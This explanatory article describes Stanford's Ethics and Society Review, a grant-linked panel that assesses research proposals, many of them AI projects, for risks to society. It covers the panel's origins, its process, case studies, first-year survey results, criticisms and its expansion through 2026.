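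Bernstein expected researchers to complain about red tape, but they mostly didn't, and everyone who answered the first-year survey was willing to go through the ESR again. The burden on reviewers is a more serious problem. David Magnus told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. In their letter to the NSF, the founders suggested that adding one or two panelists to an existing merit review, where the funder judges scientific quality, might take less time than setting up a separate process. This sensible suggestion weakens the case for copying the ESR as a freestanding body.

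The founders have most trouble answering the objection that a review can make a project look respectable without changing it. Prunkl and colleagues warned that impact statements could give readers a false sense of security and teach researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end. Britain's main research funder dropped the separate impact section from its applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. The Data Ethics Club thought the researchers behind one proposal, to monitor employees' stress, had not really responded to the concerns raised. The club also objected that the founders had measured how participants felt about the process and not whether it achieved its purpose.

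The founders reply that researchers can't receive the money until the panel is satisfied. They can also point to the toxicity team, who consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the ESR for more help without being told to. A single favorable case chosen by the founders is weak evidence. A change to a written plan would be better evidence if somebody later checked that the researchers had carried it out.

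Making ethics review a condition of funding could also threaten academic freedom by giving reviewers too much control over what researchers study. This concern is weaker while the ESR serves only one institute, because it can hold up a grant but cannot forbid a study, and a researcher who disagrees with the panel can look for money elsewhere. But researchers who want to avoid the panel's questions can do the same, and the Data Ethics Club predicted that people would shop around for the funder with the fewest hurdles. Companies that pay for their own research don't have to apply to a funder, and a student with a laptop and a public dataset may not need a grant.

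The obvious remedy is to persuade bigger funders to make ethics review a condition of funding too. According to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024), a section of the CHIPS and Science Act directs the NSF to bring ethical and social considerations into merit review. When the NSF asked for ideas on how to do this, the founders of the Ethics and Society Review wrote a letter urging it to ask applicants about potential harm to society.

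But a researcher who clashes with the NSF has fewer other funders to turn to than one who clashes with HAI. *Science under threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) found that after the US government released a list of undesirable words in early 2025, economists at universities that relied heavily on NSF money sharply reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts, especially in work on gender, race and the environment. The list had nothing to do with the ESR, but the economists' response suggests how readily researchers adjust to what they think a funder wants. The founders' letter does not discuss how to stop officials from using a review of social harm to discourage research they dislike.

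## How the review was launched in 2020

The ESR began with a failed grant application involving Debra Satz and Michael Bernstein. In an email about the application, Satz mentioned that IRBs were concerned with risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein later told Stanford University that her comment "gave words to much of the uncertainty" he had faced as a computer scientist. He kept thinking about it until he had a plan to attach a review of ethics and social impact to grant funding.

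Bernstein took the plan to Margaret Levi, who had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. They pitched it to the leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards research grants across the university. James Landay, a computer scientist and HAI's associate director, liked it. He explained in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that HAI had always wanted researchers to think about society at the start of a project, but had no way to make them do it "other than saying, 'Hey, we think it's important.'" HAI's leaders then put Bernstein and Levi in touch with David Magnus, who became the fourth founder. According to HAI's article, all four founders approached Landay together, but the order of events given here comes from Bernstein's first-hand account.

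### The founders and their backers

Satz supplied the distinction that the whole case for the review depends on. She was also dean of Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, which probably helped the founders recruit professors for a panel. Bernstein had the idea of using grants and knew how AI researchers work. Levi directed the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a Stanford research center with staff who could run a review. Magnus directed the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics and had more experience with ethics review than the others.

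Levi called two people outside this group, Betsy Rajala and Quinn Waeiss, "the key players" in putting the ESR into practice and evaluating it. Rajala was the program director of CASBS, and Waeiss, whom early papers list as Charla Waeiss, was a consultant there. Both co-wrote the founders' papers.

HAI provided the proposals to review and the grant money researchers wanted. CASBS ran the review through the Ethics, Society and Technology Hub, a temporary university initiative that Levi led with Rob Reich, another political scientist. In September 2020, Stanford News' *Ethics, Society and Technology Hub embeds ethics in teaching and research* reported that the Hub had awarded a grant to help support "an ethical review board for technology research."

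More money came from outside Stanford, through a grant from the Public Interest Technology University Network that was open only to members. The network had 36 member institutions, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost*. Satz, Bernstein and Levi proposed the new board in their grant application (*STANU Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021). HAI, which had adopted the program, also helped pay for the study of it.

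### The 2020 form

The pilot began in spring 2020 under the name Ethics Review Board (ERB). Applicants for that year's small "seed" grants wrote a statement of about one page, following the instructions in Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*. They started by describing the most important risks of their project at three levels:

- **Society:** the society the research is aimed at, taken as a whole, such as American society.
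- **Subgroups:** groups within that society, because risks do not fall evenly and marginalized people may be more exposed.
- **The world:** everyone else, including societies the research is not aimed at but might still affect, for instance through abuse in developing regions.

Researchers then had to state general principles for reducing those risks and turn them into design decisions. The form gave the example of a health care algorithm that might be biased against Black people. Its researchers could propose the principle that everyone building such algorithms should audit them for risks to underrepresented groups, then describe how they would collect the data for their own audit. Teams that lacked the necessary expertise had to explain how they would get it.

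The review required design decisions because, as Bernstein and colleagues found, early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which made the project look safer without changing it. It also required principles. Harm to society often comes from other people who build on the work, so the founders wanted applicants to think about what the whole field should do, though a principle in a Stanford grant application doesn't bind anyone else in the field.

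The founders promised applicants that the goal was "not to act as a filter" but to help them do successful research that was good for society. If the researchers and the board could not agree, HAI's executive leadership would make the final decision, so the board had no veto. HAI had already decided that it wanted to fund these projects, which gave it some reason to side with the researchers.

### From merit review to the money

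Every applicant had to write a statement about harm to society. HAI first put the proposals through its ordinary merit review, then sent the ones it had provisionally chosen to fund, along with their statements, to the ESR. Only those applicants got a reply.

At least two members of the faculty panel read each proposal. One knew the general field, such as medicine or engineering, and the other brought a different perspective. Each scored the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). They also commented on whether the researchers had identified the risks, proposed principles for dealing with them and built those principles into the research. The researchers received the comments but not the scores. The chairs used the scores to choose the most worrying projects for discussion at a panel meeting.

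After the meeting, the ESR cleared some projects immediately and asked the researchers on others to respond. The panelists' comments were anonymous and a chair handled all further correspondence, to prevent conflict between panelists and their colleagues. The chair passed the researchers' response to the panelists, gathered their views and wrote back. If email didn't resolve the issues, the two sides could meet. According to Stanford University's web page on the ESR, this exchange usually takes one to two weeks.

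When the panel was satisfied, the ESR recommended the project and HAI released the money. HAI had to leave time for the review in the grant schedule and let the panel contact researchers before they had official news of their grants.

### Sarah Billington's sensing buildings

Sarah Billington, a professor of civil engineering, led one of the teams in the pilot. She wanted to design buildings that use sensors and machine learning to detect how their occupants are doing and adjust to support their well-being. Her team already planned to protect the occupants' privacy.

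The reviewers were still worried and asked whether somebody could eventually use the system in a "Big Brother" way, to monitor employees or to care only about their productivity. They also raised the possibility that a future employer in the building would misuse the sensors. Billington told Stanford HAI that her team had not thoroughly considered this possibility. Such an employer might move in years after the study ended, so this was the sort of later use that an IRB should leave out of its risk assessment.

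Billington's team wrote back to clarify the project's purpose and safeguards. The team began considering new ways to combine and anonymize the data, and expanded its research to ask how people do and don't want others to use information about them. The reviewers also suggested that Billington speak up for privacy in her field, and she did in her next talk.

This is a good but fairly modest example of what the founders hoped for. Billington said the review "deepened the conversations around privacy that we were already having," so the team was already receptive to the panel's concerns. When HAI published her account in June 2021, the team was still considering how to handle the data. The review had clearly changed the team's plans, but no building had been finished, so it was too early to see whether occupants were any safer.

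### The first year's results

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for HAI's large Hoffman-Yee grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked 16 teams to respond, including all six Hoffman-Yee teams and ten seed teams. Three of those seed teams went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one panelist had been interested in vetoing several.

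A perfect pass rate could mean that the panel fixed the problems or that it settled for too little, and there are signs of both. One of the large project teams wanted to build AI tutors for schools. Panelists asked whether the tutors would become an excuse to replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to consulting experts in educational equity throughout.

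The review of the project to monitor stress at work went less well. The researchers recognized that governments and employers might use the technology for surveillance, but proposed no specific way to prevent this. When the panel asked for one, they explained how they would protect their data but did not address what should happen once companies sold the technology. The panel passed the project after they promised to explain its privacy protections in all their papers.

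Panelists raised new ethical issues on 26 of the 35 seed projects. This is the best evidence that the panel added something, because it comes from the written reviews rather than from opinions about them. But the ESR had cleared 18 of those 26 projects without asking for a response, so their researchers learned of risks they had missed but did not have to address them. Panelists offered specific ways to reduce a risk only six times.

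Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues by theme. These were the most common, counted by seed project:

| Issue | Raised by applicants | Raised by panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to the IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Whether affected people have a part in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
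| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panelists' counts are mostly lower because they cover only issues the applicants had not already raised. Harm to particular groups was the risk researchers most often overlooked.

### What the researchers thought

The founders' team surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects after the review ended. Researchers from 23 projects (66 percent) responded. Interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty then spoke to 16 researchers from 15 of the projects between December 2020 and February 2021.

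All respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, but only 58 percent felt that it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review* gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 87 to 100 percent for willingness and 37 to 77 percent for influence. The survey had too few respondents to establish whether the ESR influenced most projects or only a large minority.

The unanimous result is also a little less impressive than it seems, because 37 percent of the respondents whose projects the ESR cleared at once would go through it again only if a funder required it. All the respondents who had to reply to the panel said they would go through the review again voluntarily.

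In the interviews, only four of the 16 researchers named a concrete change they had made, including one who had changed the project's main research question. Six others said it was too early to tell but expected the review to shape their work. Another thought the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, even though the review took place before funding.

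Some of the benefit came from writing the statement. One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Another found the later rounds "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the ESR differed from an IRB. The most common complaint was that researchers wanted more help. A medical researcher said the panel had raised ethical issues without explaining how serious they were or whether the project's benefits outweighed them.

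Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their study. They had no baseline because they had not measured what researchers thought or did about ethics before the review. The survey relied on researchers' own reports of whether their projects had changed. A few participants had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR and were likely to view it favorably. The survey also left out everyone whom HAI had turned down on merit. Those applicants had written a statement but received no grant, so they might have been more critical of the added paperwork.

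### Applicants who wrote about the wrong risks

In 14 of the 35 seed proposals, applicants used the statement to discuss matters that an IRB should handle. Some wrote about how to keep a robotic assistive device from hurting people in laboratory tests, for example. Panelists made the same mistake, and often asked for more about participants' consent or data privacy.

The 2020 form may have partly caused the problem. It explained that IRBs deal with harm to research participants, but its opening prompt told applicants to consider "autonomy and consent from those you are getting data from," which is close to what an IRB would ask. The researchers also had little besides the form to guide them, since almost none of the interviewees had been through a structured ethics review of this kind.

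The founders rewrote the instructions. Stanford University's later version, which dates from after the ESR had worked with more than 70 proposals, tells applicants to leave out anything that directly affects study participants, such as fair pay. The founders also responded to requests for more help by adding a table of common risks, with a sample principle and a sample commitment for each. Applicants now gave a description, a principle and a design commitment for each risk, instead of using the three levels.

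The founders also began saying that their role was to "act as a coach, not a reviewer." They had noticed that professors on the panel tended to fall back on criticizing the statement, as academic reviewers do, when they were supposed to be helping to improve the project.

### What became of the design

By June 2021 the Ethics Review Board had become the Ethics and Society Review, and it soon expanded beyond HAI. Slides by Bernstein and colleagues report 92 proposals in the first two years, in partnership with HAI and Stanford's Woods Institute for the Environment. The slides also show a triage step before the faculty panel, which the founders had suggested in 2021. They estimated then that having staff or junior researchers sort the proposals first could halve the number professors had to read. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the expansion, according to CASBS's *A Model for Reducing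 the Societal Harms of Research* (2022).

The Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), a promotional brochure, reported that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service was learning about it. The brochure did not name the companies.

The Hub's leaders had expected it to last three to five years, after which Stanford's permanent centers would take over its projects. The ESR moved to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, where Rajala became its program director and the four founders remained its co-chairs.

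In November 2024, the program's leaders reported that they had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024). That is a respectable total for a small staff and a panel of busy professors. But if it includes the same kinds of proposals as the earlier figure of 92, the pace slowed after the second year.

HAI still requires the review for its main seed grants. Its 2025 and 2026 calls for proposals each offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and required applicants to use the last page of a three-page proposal for the ESR statement. It is less clear whether HAI still requires the review for its large grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* asks teams to discuss "risks and payoffs" in a letter of intent and does not mention the ESR, but HAI published the requirements for full proposals separately.

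Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants* both list the ESR's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners. This seems to conflict with the promise in 2020 that the review would not be a filter. It may only mean that HAI reads the recommendations before it releases the money, as it always has, but an applicant could reasonably conclude that a worrying statement might keep the team from winning a grant.

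The founders also hoped to check on projects after they were funded. In 2021 they were arranging for HAI to ask grant holders for a brief update on their ESR statements, in case a project had changed enough to need another review. Under the 2026 call, seed grant winners must submit a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but they are not asked to report whether they kept the promises in their ESR statements.
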